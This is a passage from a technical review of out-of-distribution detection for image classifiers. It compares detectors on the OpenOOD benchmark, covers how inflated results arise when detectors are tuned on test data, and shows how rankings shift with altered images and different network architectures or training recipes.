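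Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear winner partly to inconsistent evaluation in earlier work. Such inconsistency may explain why developers tuned their methods for different datasets, but the rankings in this table change even though every method was evaluated the same way.

The softmax baseline from 2016 remains hard to beat consistently. Of the other 19 post-hoc detectors, only temperature scaling has a higher AUROC in both groups on all four benchmarks. It is a small modification of the baseline, the same as ODIN without the pixel shift. Its advantage ranges from 0.1 to 2.3 points, and 0.1 points is less than the variation between training runs.

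On ImageNet-1K's near-OOD images, the Mahalanobis distance performs close to chance, with an AUROC of 55.4%. The relative Mahalanobis distance also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and uses the distance to it as a reference, which raises the AUROC to 77.0%.

### Methods that change the training

Some methods change training without using any OOD examples. RotPred also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm scales the logits to a fixed length during training. On CIFAR-10, RotPred had a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7% and LogitNorm had a far-OOD AUROC of 96.7%, two to three points above the best post-hoc detectors.

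This advantage disappears on ImageNet-1K, where ASH beats every training method in both groups. There, LogitNorm has a lower near-OOD AUROC than softmax (74.6% versus 76.0%), although it does better on far-OOD images. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training methods may need larger networks or longer training at this scale.

The comparison on ImageNet-1K is also less complete. Three training methods (CSI, VOS and NPOS) have no results because they needed more computing power than Zhang and colleagues had. Where no official ImageNet network existed, the team retrained a standard one for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, which might be too little for a method designed to shape the whole training process. They ran the ImageNet-1K tests only once, so small differences, such as the 0.2 points between ReAct and temperature scaling on near-OOD images, may be noise.

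Most training methods reduced classification accuracy by less than one point, with exceptions such as CSI, which lowered it from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100. A developer who looked only at AUROC would miss this drop.

### Slow progress on near-OOD images

On ImageNet-1K, detectors that do better on far-OOD images also tend to do better on near-OOD images, but the near-OOD gains are much smaller. Compared with softmax, ASH raises far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 95.7%, closing 71% of the gap to a perfect score, but it raises near-OOD AUROC only from 76.0% to 78.2%, closing 9% of the gap. On ImageNet-200's near-OOD images, temperature scaling is the only post-hoc detector that beats softmax, by 0.4 points.

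Zhang and colleagues' second explanation, besides the difficulty of the images, is that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

Wrong labels probably contribute too. If OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard is as contaminated as the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected, an ideal detector could reach an AUROC of only about 79% on it. Its near-OOD average would then be about 90%, even with a perfect score on NINCO. A real detector could score higher by picking up differences between the image sources.

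### Data augmentation

Data augmentation alters training images so that a network sees more varied examples of each class. Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods, none designed specifically for OOD detection, and combined them with post-hoc detectors. AugMix, which blends each image with altered copies of itself, worked best.

| Training on ImageNet-1K | Softmax near | ASH near | ASH far | Classification accuracy |
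|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0 | 78.2 | 95.7 | 76.2 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 82.2 | 96.1 | 77.6 |
| RandAugment | 76.6 | 79.8 | 95.0 | 76.9 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 79.1 | 93.9 | 76.8 |
| PixMix | 76.9 | 78.9 | 92.2 | 77.4 |
| RegMixup | 77.0 | 78.5 | 95.4 | 76.7 |
| StyleAugment | 75.8 | 78.2 | 94.9 | 74.7 |

AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points with softmax and by 4.0 points with ASH, the stronger detector. AugMix with ASH reached 82.2%, the best near-OOD score in the study.

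The evidence for augmentation in general is weaker. The other five methods lowered ASH's far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. On ImageNet-200, AugMix was again the only method to improve ASH's near-OOD result, from 82.4% to 82.9%, while RegMixup reduced it to 79.4%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images keep a network from relying on fine patterns that happen to accompany a class, since the same patterns in an OOD image could trigger a confident prediction. They didn't test this explanation, which would also have to account for the cases where augmentation made detection worse.

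### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues measured how long a ResNet-50 takes to process 200 ImageNet images and compute the detection scores on one graphics card. Softmax, the maximum logit and ReAct add little to the network's normal running time. Other methods, including ASH, nearest neighbours and RotPred, can take orders of magnitude longer in OpenOOD's implementation. ReAct may therefore be a better choice than ASH where speed matters, since it achieves about four fifths of ASH's far-OOD gain over softmax.

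Nearest neighbours also needs a lot of memory, because it compares each input with stored training features. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature values per image, so at four bytes per value, the features for ImageNet's 1.2 million training images take up about 10 gigabytes. A developer can reduce this by storing only a sample. Zhang and colleagues also warn that features taken from training images could expose private data to an attacker.

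### The leaderboard since 2023

The home page of the public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings, four for the standard benchmarks and two for full-spectrum detection on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. Its only news item is the June 2023 launch.

OpenOOD has continued to grow, and by June 2026 the README by Yang and colleagues listed more than 60 supported methods, including newer post-hoc detectors such as SCALE, fDBD, AdaSCALE and NCI.

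Some later results on ImageNet are higher than those in the 2023 study. An undated third-party table, HyperAI's *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, lists a near-OOD AUROC of 81.4% for SCALE, which rescales a network's activations, and 84.0% for ISH, a training method from the same paper. ISH's result is 1.8 points higher than that of AugMix with ASH. The table doesn't name the benchmark, but it is probably ImageNet-1K, because SCALE's classification accuracy of 76.18% is identical to that of OpenOOD's ResNet-50. The table has only these two entries, and detectors from 2025 or 2026 may have done better. On far-OOD images, AugMix with ASH had already reached 96.1%, which left little room for improvement.

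Version 2 had not appeared by mid-June 2026, and version 1.5 was still the latest release. Zhang and colleagues had planned to extend the benchmark to object detection, segmentation and language tasks. A later call for collaborators, still in the README's source text but not displayed, lists text, vision-language models and large language models instead.

A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that extending the code to new tasks will be easier than getting good results on them. They applied three detectors to a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face, and used textures and scenes as OOD images. The energy score had an AUROC of 63.7% on scenes but 45.3% on textures, which is worse than guessing. The maximum logit had the opposite pattern, with 41.5% on scenes and 59.6% on textures, as did softmax. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the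 framework works for new tasks, because at least one detector beat guessing by almost ten points on each dataset. But a user would need to know the type of OOD image in advance to choose the right detector.

OpenOOD is widely known among researchers. The paper by Yang and colleagues had 150 citations in the Scopus database by March 2026, and the code had about 1,050 stars on GitHub in June 2026. These numbers don't show how many papers follow the version 1.5 protocol. Zhang and colleagues' survey of more than 100 papers can't either, because it appeared in the paper that introduced the protocol.

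CombOOD still used the old test sets almost a year after OpenOOD 1.5 came out. Researchers can use some of the new datasets without OpenOOD's evaluator through a separate library, pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*). Their results are comparable with the leaderboard only if they also use the same network weights, image preprocessing and tuning rules.

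## Tuning detectors on the anomalies they are tested on

OpenOOD provides separate OOD validation images because the developers of several well-known detectors had tuned their settings on the same data they used to report results. Zhang and colleagues name ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance, Generalized ODIN and OpenGAN. They call the practice erroneous and warn that it makes results overoptimistic.

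Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's two settings, the temperature and the pixel shift, on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset. They tried 210 combinations (10 temperatures and 21 shift sizes), kept the one with the lowest FPR95 and reported results on the rest of that dataset. The full version of the Mahalanobis detector needed more fitting because it combines distances from several layers of the network, and its developers fitted one weight per layer to ID and OOD images. Each OOD dataset therefore had its own set of weights, as Lee and Kang point out in *Dataset identity, not novelty* (2026).

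Both detectors did badly in OpenOOD. ODIN had a higher AUROC than softmax in every comparison in its paper's main results. In OpenOOD, its near-OOD AUROC is below softmax's on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.2 on CIFAR-10. The multi-layer Mahalanobis detector has an AUROC of 46.3% on CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, which is worse than guessing and 12.4 points below the single-layer version. These results don't isolate the effect of tuning, because OpenOOD also uses different test images and networks.

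### Why held-out images are not enough

Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN on 1,000 images and tested it on the remaining images from the same dataset, so it could not benefit from memorising the tuning images. But the test images showed the same kinds of subject and had been prepared in the same way.

If a developer fits a detector on half of the SVHN house numbers and tests it on the other half, a rule that amounts to "flag anything with large digits" will work as well on the second half as on the first, but it will miss an unknown animal. The test shows that the rule works on new house numbers, but the developer wants to know whether it works on new kinds of image.

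Shafaei and colleagues had already measured this problem for detectors tested on a third dataset. Researchers who train classifiers to work across different image styles face it too. Lee and Kang write that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called any choice made with data from the test domain "oracle selection" and asked authors to disclose it.

Liang and colleagues wrote that the choice of OOD images for tuning ODIN "appears to be unimportant", citing an experiment in an appendix. This could well be true of ODIN, which has two settings, but it may not hold for a detector with hundreds of weights.

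### Two ways to fit the same detector

Lee and Kang, of Hongik University, measured how much a detector improves when it is fitted on data from the OOD dataset it will be tested on. They split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and each OOD dataset t into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They fitted the same detector in two ways.

- In the *usual protocol*, they fit it on A and $t_a$, so it has seen other images from the dataset it will be tested on.
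- In the *hold-out protocol*, they fit it on A and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, so it has never seen dataset t.

Both versions are then scored on B and $t_b$. For example, if half of iNaturalist's plants are the test data for an ImageNet classifier, the usual protocol fits the detector on the other half, while the hold-out protocol fits it on half of SSB-hard, NINCO, Textures and OpenImage-O.

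If w(t) is the AUROC under the usual protocol and h(t) the AUROC under the hold-out protocol, the *inflation* is the average gap over the set T of OOD datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\bigl(w(t) - h(t)\bigr)$$

Lee and Kang also needed a baseline that fits nothing to OOD data. They compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_c$ from an image to each class c and combine the distances into a score they call VarRatio:

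$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c d_c(x)$$

An image that clearly belongs to one class is close to that class and far from most others, so its smallest distance is low and the variance of its distances is high. With distances of 2, 10 and 12, it scores about −2.2. An image roughly equally far from every class, with distances of 7, 8 and 9, scores about 2.4.

### How much of the gain survives

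Lee and Kang tested 11 public ImageNet networks on OpenOOD's five OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100 they trained six architectures three times each and used six OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC in per cent. (A few gaps differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

| What Lee and Kang fitted | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
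|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
| One constant, chosen on the validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
| One constant, chosen on the test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| Linear fit on 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| Small network on the same 13 scores | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
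| Linear fit on all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |

The last row has the largest inflation. Under the usual protocol, a linear fit on all the network's features seems to nearly solve OOD detection on ImageNet. Excluding the test dataset from the fitting data removes about three quarters of the fit's advantage over VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, the same fit ends up 6.1 points below VarRatio, so a developer would have done better without fitting anything.

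The difference is even larger at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the linear fit on all features misses 5.0% of the OOD images under the usual protocol and 35.3% when the dataset is held out. On CIFAR-100 it misses 26.2% and 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

The labelling errors in SSB-hard are another sign that the usual score doesn't measure novelty. A detector that responded only to unknown objects would reach an estimated 79% on SSB-hard. The fit averages 98.91% over five datasets, so it must reach at least 94.5% on SSB-hard, even with perfect scores on the other four. It must therefore use other differences between SSB-hard and ImageNet.

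Ordinary overfitting, in which a model with too many parameters memorises its training data, doesn't explain the results well. Lee and Kang trained models of increasing size on the same 13 summary scores, from a linear fit with 13 parameters to a network with about 540,000. The usual AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC barely changed, from 90.2% to 89.8%. A linear fit on all of a typical network's features has only about 1,000 parameters, but its inflation was twice that of the 540,000-parameter network.

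### Choosing one constant is safe

The second row of the table is closest to what OpenOOD's users normally do. The constant is α in $\min_c d_c - \alpha \operatorname{Var}_c d_c$, the score of a 2026 detector called MahaVar. Lee and Kang chose α from 26 values, using half of the dataset from which OpenOOD takes its validation images (OpenImage-O for ImageNet, TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100). They found no inflation on average, and no ImageNet network changed by more than 0.28 points. Changes for individual CIFAR-100 architectures ranged from −1.19 to 0.52.

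This test is flawed, as Lee and Kang acknowledge, because OpenImage-O and TinyImageNet are also test sets. The detector was therefore tuned on one of the five test sources for ImageNet, or one of the six for CIFAR-100. Their conclusion is still plausible, since even choosing α on the test dataset itself inflated results by only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

The result also partly supports Liang and colleagues' claim about ODIN, because a detector with only two settings can learn little about a particular dataset. But Lee and Kang didn't test ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector with its per-layer weights.

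Tuning the constant was safe but gained almost nothing. With tuning, the AUROC was 0.3 points above VarRatio's on ImageNet and 0.1 points below on CIFAR-100.

### The direction of one dataset

Lee and Kang explain the inflation geometrically. A network maps each image to a point in a feature space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a dataset forms a cloud of points. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the centre of the ID cloud to the centre of OOD dataset t, measured relative to the spread of the ID features.

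A linear detector scores an image by its position along one direction. If it has seen dataset t, the best direction runs along $\Delta_t$, straight from the ID cloud to that dataset. Otherwise it uses the average displacement of the other datasets, which points at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. The difference in separation between the two protocols is then

$$d'_{\text{usual}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t),$$

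where d′ is the distance between the mean ID and OOD scores in standard deviations. For normally distributed scores, AUROC is again $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

For example, suppose the displacement has length 2, so the usual protocol gives an AUROC of 92.1%. If the other datasets lie in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the held-out detector still separates the clouds by 1.8 standard deviations and has an AUROC of 89.8%. With a cosine of 0.4, the separation falls to 0.8 and the AUROC to 71.4%.

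Adding features usually makes the displacement longer, which raises the usual score and allows it to be inflated more. The angle depends on what kind of information the detector uses.

Lee and Kang compared the formula's predictions with the inflation they had measured for about 25 sets of inputs on each ImageNet network, 274 cases in all. The rank correlation was 0.973. The sizes matched less closely, with measured inflation between three quarters and five thirds of the predicted values. The formula assumes a linear detector and clouds of the same shape, so it only loosely describes the small networks in the table.

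They suggest that practitioners can use the formula to predict inflation without running the hold-out protocol. This avoids a second round of fitting, but it still requires images from dataset t and several others. Developers cannot use the formula to predict how a detector will do on a source that nobody has collected.

### Hiding which class an image resembles

Inflation was far greater when a detector's inputs revealed which known class an image resembles. Consider a classifier for cats, dogs, cars and trucks. Foxes might lie at distances of 6, 4, 12 and 12 from these classes, and vans at 12, 12, 6 and 4. A detector fitted to foxes can learn to flag images that lie fairly close to both cats and dogs, but this doesn't help it find vans. Sorting each list first turns both into 4, 6, 12 and 12, so whatever the detector learns about foxes also applies to vans.

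Lee and Kang used this idea in a controlled comparison of two linear fits. One used the distances to all classes in a fixed order, and the other used the same distances sorted from smallest to largest. Both also used the squared length of the feature vector, so on ImageNet each had the same 1,001 numbers as input. Only the fixed order preserved which class each distance belonged to.

A separate comparison tested two linear fits with 13 inputs each. One used the summary scores, such as the smallest distance and the energy, none of which identifies a class. The other used the image's position along 13 random directions in feature space, which can indicate closeness to a particular class.

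| Input to the linear fit | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | Inflation | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class distances, sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 3.11 | 86.85 | 80.02 | 6.83 |
| All class distances, in class order | 98.44 | 90.11 | 8.33 | 92.95 | 76.12 | 16.83 |
| 13 summary scores | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 random feature directions | 69.35 | 58.44 | 10.92 | 75.11 | 54.70 | 20.41 |

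In both comparisons, the input that reveals the class had more inflation on all 17 networks. In the formula, this difference comes from the angle. The cosine averaged 0.91 for the inputs tried on ImageNet that hide the class and 0.42 for those that reveal it.

The random directions make poor detectors, so Lee and Kang check whether their large inflation is just noise by comparing pairs of detectors of similar or better quality. On ImageNet, a fit on all distances in class order has a higher held-out AUROC than a fit on 13 directions of the sorted distances (90.1% against 88.5%), and its inflation is still 3.7 times as large.

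A detector with high inflation can therefore still be useful. On ImageNet, the distances in class order gave a slightly better held-out AUROC than the sorted ones, and the linear fit on all features had the best held-out result in the first table. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed. Lee and Kang warn that comparing held-out scores is less stable than comparing inflation, because on ImageNet the result also depends on how they weight the OOD datasets and how strongly they penalize large weights.

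### More datasets for fitting

The hold-out results depend on how many OOD datasets the detector can learn from. On ImageNet, the fit on distances in class order had a held-out AUROC of 84.8% with one other dataset, well below VarRatio, and 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0% with one dataset to 76.1% with five. Inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets available, so a developer with dozens of varied OOD datasets might lose much less than these figures suggest. A developer with a single validation dataset would probably lose more.

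Lee and Kang's preprint appeared in October 2026, so other groups have had little time to check it. It covers two benchmarks and mostly linear detectors. Its CIFAR-100 tests use the original TinyImageNet validation images, whereas OpenOOD removes those that overlap with CIFAR classes. Lee and Kang reproduced OpenOOD's published near-OOD results for softmax, maximum logit, energy and ViM on a ResNet-50 to within 0.02 points, which is some evidence that their ImageNet code is correct.

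The findings matter most for papers that fit many weights to OOD data, for instance to combine several detectors. They matter less for OpenOOD's main ranking, because most post-hoc detectors there have only a few settings to tune.

### Avoiding OOD data altogether

A developer could avoid the problem by choosing settings without OOD data. Lee and Kang tried one such method, from *Tuning out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors without given OOD data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which retrains the classifier on subsets of its classes. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was lower than VarRatio's, and the constant it chose varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes were left out.

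Copying a constant from a published paper is also risky. Lee and Kang compared two ResNet-50 networks that had been trained differently. The best α on OpenImage-O was 0.0761 for one and 0.0073 for the other, because α depends on the scale of the distances. VarRatio avoids this problem because rescaling the features adds the same amount to every image's score, which leaves the order of the images unchanged.

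On each benchmark, VarRatio also had the best average AUROC of the 11 detectors Lee and Kang compared, even though they tuned four of the others on the test sets. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, however, it scored 76.5%, less than softmax's 78.1%. VarRatio has no constant to tune, but its developers chose the formula when OpenOOD's test sets were already public. A test on new OOD datasets would be more convincing.

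### Outlier exposure and similar training images

Outlier exposure can have the same problem, because the auxiliary images may resemble one of the test sets. OpenOOD gives the auxiliary and test data different classes, but on its CIFAR benchmarks the auxiliary images come from ImageNet, as does TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets.

The table compares outlier exposure with softmax in Zhang and colleagues' results (AUROC in per cent).

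| ID data | Auxiliary images | Softmax, near | Outlier exposure, near | Softmax, far | Outlier exposure, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 597 ImageNet classes | 88.03 | 94.82 | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 597 ImageNet classes | 80.27 | 88.30 | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 ImageNet classes | 83.34 | 84.84 | 90.13 | 89.02 |

On CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, outlier exposure leads all other methods, and the best post-hoc detector, the maximum logit, scores 81.05%. On the far-OOD images, nearest neighbours (82.40%), the relative Mahalanobis distance (82.92%) and Generalized ODIN (85.67%) all beat outlier exposure without using auxiliary images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble it, as those from TinyImageNet do here.

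The near-OOD figure averages results on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from each. If outlier exposure had no advantage on CIFAR-10 and scored about 80% there, it would need about 97% on TinyImageNet to reach the published average. The whole lead could therefore come from a large gain on one familiar dataset.

But similarity between the training outliers and the test anomalies doesn't explain everything. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the far-OOD AUROC by 5.3 points, although its auxiliary photographs of objects look little like the digits and textures in those test sets. Three other methods used the same auxiliary images on CIFAR-100 with little success, with near-OOD results from 77.07% to 80.95%, against 80.27% for softmax. On Fishyscapes, the outlier head found objects that had appeared online after its submission, which is also evidence that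 training on outliers can transfer.

Outlier exposure seems to help less on larger benchmarks. Lee and Kang cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2025) for this finding, and OpenOOD's results fit it. Outlier exposure improved near-OOD AUROC over softmax by 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, but by only 1.5 on ImageNet-200, where it also lowered far-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points. As of 2023, Zhang and colleagues had found no method of this kind with demonstrated success on the full ImageNet.

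## Whether image-benchmark gains survive new models and altered images

OpenOOD's main ImageNet ranking uses clean photographs and a single ResNet-50. A deployed classifier also receives blurred or snowy pictures of the classes it was trained on, and its developers may choose a newer network. With either change, many detectors lose much of their advantage, and the best detector often changes.

### Altered images of known classes

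Zhang and colleagues made the full-spectrum version of the ImageNet-1K benchmark by adding altered images of known classes to the ID side. The OOD test sets stayed the same. The altered images come from three public datasets:

- *ImageNet-C* applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The benchmark uses 10,000 images spread evenly over the 75 combinations.
- *ImageNet-R* shows 200 of the classes in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures. It has 30,000 images.
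- *ImageNet-V2* contains 10,000 new photographs, collected in much the same way as the original test images.

Near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most detectors. The table gives results in per cent. SHE compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, and MOS is a training method that sorts the classes into groups.

| Method | Standard test | Full-spectrum test | Altered images alone |
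|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47.1 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 49.9 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53.5 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60.2 |
| Maximum softmax, trained with AugMix | 77.49 | 63.14 | 50.2 |
| SHE, trained with AugMix | – | 69.66 | – |

The first four methods rank in the opposite order on the two tests. MOS had the smallest drop of any method in the study.

The last column follows from the other two. The ID side contains 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 altered images, so the full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average of the values for the two groups. If a is the AUROC on altered images alone, then for softmax

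$$\frac{45 \times 76.02 + 50a}{95} = 60.79,$$

which gives a = 47.1%. Given an altered picture of a known class and a picture of an unknown one, softmax is slightly more likely to find the known class suspicious.

Training with AugMix raised full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC by 2.4 points for softmax and 8.5 points for SHE. AugMix with SHE gave the best result Zhang and colleagues found, 69.66%, which is still below plain softmax on the standard test. On far-OOD images, SHE scored 83.0% with and without AugMix, and most other augmentation methods made SHE worse.

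### Whether a detector should flag a blurred dog

Zhang and colleagues count an alarm on a blurred dog as an error, partly because a system that rejects flagged images would lose correct answers. Their results suggest that such a system would avoid even more wrong answers. The ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.2% on ordinary images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum mixture, which implies about 35% on the altered images alone. Rejecting 100 altered images would therefore lose about 35 correct answers and prevent about 65 mistakes.

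Some researchers want detectors to flag every mistake a classifier makes, whether it misclassifies a dog or labels an unknown animal "dog". This approach is called failure detection, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) adopts it. One of the paper's metrics plots the error rate among accepted images against coverage, the share of images accepted. If a system accepts 80 of 100 images and gets 8 of those wrong, its error rate at 80% coverage is 10%. A good detector keeps this rate low by rejecting the mistakes first.

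The two goals favour different detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers and evaluated correctly classified and misclassified ID images separately. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for three detectors. GRAM compares the correlations among a network's features at several layers with those in the training data.

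| Detector | Misclassified against correct ID images | OOD against correct ID images | OOD against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Softmax scores are good at finding the classifier's mistakes, but they often fail to distinguish those mistakes from unknown objects. GRAM separates unknown objects from known ones equally well whether or not the classifier got the known ones right, and it doesn't help find ordinary mistakes. A standard OOD test penalises softmax for flagging misclassified known objects, such as dogs, although a developer might want those warnings. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at detecting misclassified images, on both convolutional networks and transformers.

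In *OpenMIBOOD*, medical researchers Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue for a third approach, in which benchmarks measure how well detectors distinguish altered images from ordinary ones instead of merging the two. Privacy rules and small datasets can make it hard to train a medical classifier that works with every scanner. A warning that an image comes from an unfamiliar scanner may then be more useful than an attempt to classify it.

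Li and colleagues point out a difficulty with using a classifier's predictions for such warnings. Engineers design networks and augment training data to keep predictions the same when an image shifts or becomes noisy. The better they succeed, the less can be learned about the alteration from the predictions.

Training for detection can also make a classifier less robust. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure on OpenOOD's auxiliary images. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the OOD sets, though not on MNIST. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and on altered images of known classes it lowered accuracy by over 10%. Standard OOD benchmarks would not measure the loss on altered images.

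### From ResNets to transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them together, whereas convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 scan it with small filters. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, which classify ImageNet images with about 81% accuracy, compared with 76% for ResNet-50. The transformers showed no clear advantage in detecting OOD images, although the researchers had expected the more accurate networks to do better.

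ASH and ReAct, the top two detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on them than on ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues suspect that developers have tailored most post-hoc methods to convolutional networks. ReAct caps unusually high feature values, which suits ResNet-50 because its final features are never negative. A transformer's final features can be positive or negative, so capping only high values may miss many unusual ones.

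Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that the best detectors depended on the architecture. They used smaller image datasets and grouped the OOD sets as near, mid or far by distance measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and text. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while geometric scores became more competitive on more distant ones. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading detectors mostly measured how much of an image's feature vector cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the training features.

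### One architecture, 56 training recipes

The best detector can differ even between networks with the same architecture. Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 publicly available versions of ResNet-50, none of them optimised for OOD detection. All were trained on ImageNet but with different methods, including the original recipe, adversarial training (using images altered to fool the network), data augmentation, self-supervised learning and newer recipes designed for higher accuracy.

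The study used OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets plus digits, clothing pictures and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor. It also retuned the detectors' settings, so the defaults, which suit the original recipe, should not have biased the comparison.

The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists the mean AUROC of the 21 detectors on each network. The table gives some of these means, in per cent.

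| Training | Classification accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6 | 70.6 |
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| A1 recipe | 80.1 | 84.7 |
| A1h recipe | 80.2 | 75.7 |
| TorchVision's second recipe | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Among networks no more accurate than the original recipe's, higher accuracy tended to go with better detection (rank correlation 0.38). Among more accurate networks, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and the most accurate network in the study had a mean AUROC almost 15 points below the original's. Accuracy is a poor guide to detection even between closely related recipes, as A1 and A1h differ by 0.01 points in accuracy but 9 points in AUROC.

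Krumpl and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' features. MixUp trains on blends of two images with blended labels, such as 60% dog and 40% car, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. TorchVision's second recipe uses both. Compared with the original recipe, these methods compress the features into a smaller space and narrow the range of the largest logit, so ID and OOD images overlap more. The same effect may explain why Xiong and colleagues found TorchVision's later weights worse for OOD detection.

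Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to measure how much each factor contributed to the differences in AUROC. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variance, the combination of network and detector 21%, the network alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. Near-OOD images were difficult for every detector, which hid some of the combination's effect. When the researchers left those images out, the combination's share rose to about a third.

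OpenOOD's main ranking covers only one of these networks. ASH, SCALE and ReAct do best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, the version on which their developers probably tested them. Krumpl and colleagues call such methods specialists. GRAM and fDBD, which measures distances to the boundaries between classes, lose only about two points on average when another network replaces the original.

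The specialists' progress was real, however. SCALE still had the best mean rank over all 56 networks, at 5.2 out of 21, ahead of GRAM at 6.5. But on average, about four detectors still beat SCALE on each network.

GRAM's second place is surprising, because it ranked 16th of 19 post-hoc detectors on both near-OOD and far-OOD ImageNet images in OpenOOD v1.5. The two evaluations used different test sets and different code. Krumpl and colleagues used a version of OpenOOD that Humblot-Renaux had modified to follow GRAM's official implementation, including its use of intermediate layers. Part of GRAM's poor reputation may therefore come from OpenOOD's implementation.

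Krumpl and colleagues advise developers to trust the established rankings if they use a conventionally trained network. For networks trained with newer recipes or strong regularisation, they recommend either using more stable detectors, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis distance, or running a separate evaluation. Their study covers one architecture in detail, and a preliminary test on transformers gave similar results.

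### Choosing a detector from the network itself

If the best detector depends on the network, a developer needs a way to choose one without knowing which OOD images will appear. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict good detectors from the training features alone. Their method uses neural collapse, in which long training tends to cluster each class's features tightly around their average, spread the class averages out evenly, and align the output layer's weights with those averages.

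They summarised the degree of collapse in eight numbers and trained a simple model for each detector to predict whether it would be among the best. They trained these models on one kind of convolutional network, VGG-13, and tested them on another, ResNet-18. For each ResNet-18, the models produced a shortlist of detectors without using any OOD data for that network.

The test measured *regret*, the gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector available. Average regret was 55% to 80% lower than when always using the strongest single detector. But this comparison favours the shortlist, because it is scored by its best member, while a developer would still have to choose among its members without OOD data. The test also transferred predictions only between two convolutional networks on small images, so it does not show that predictions from convolutional networks would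 work for a transformer.

### Pretrained models and familiar unknowns

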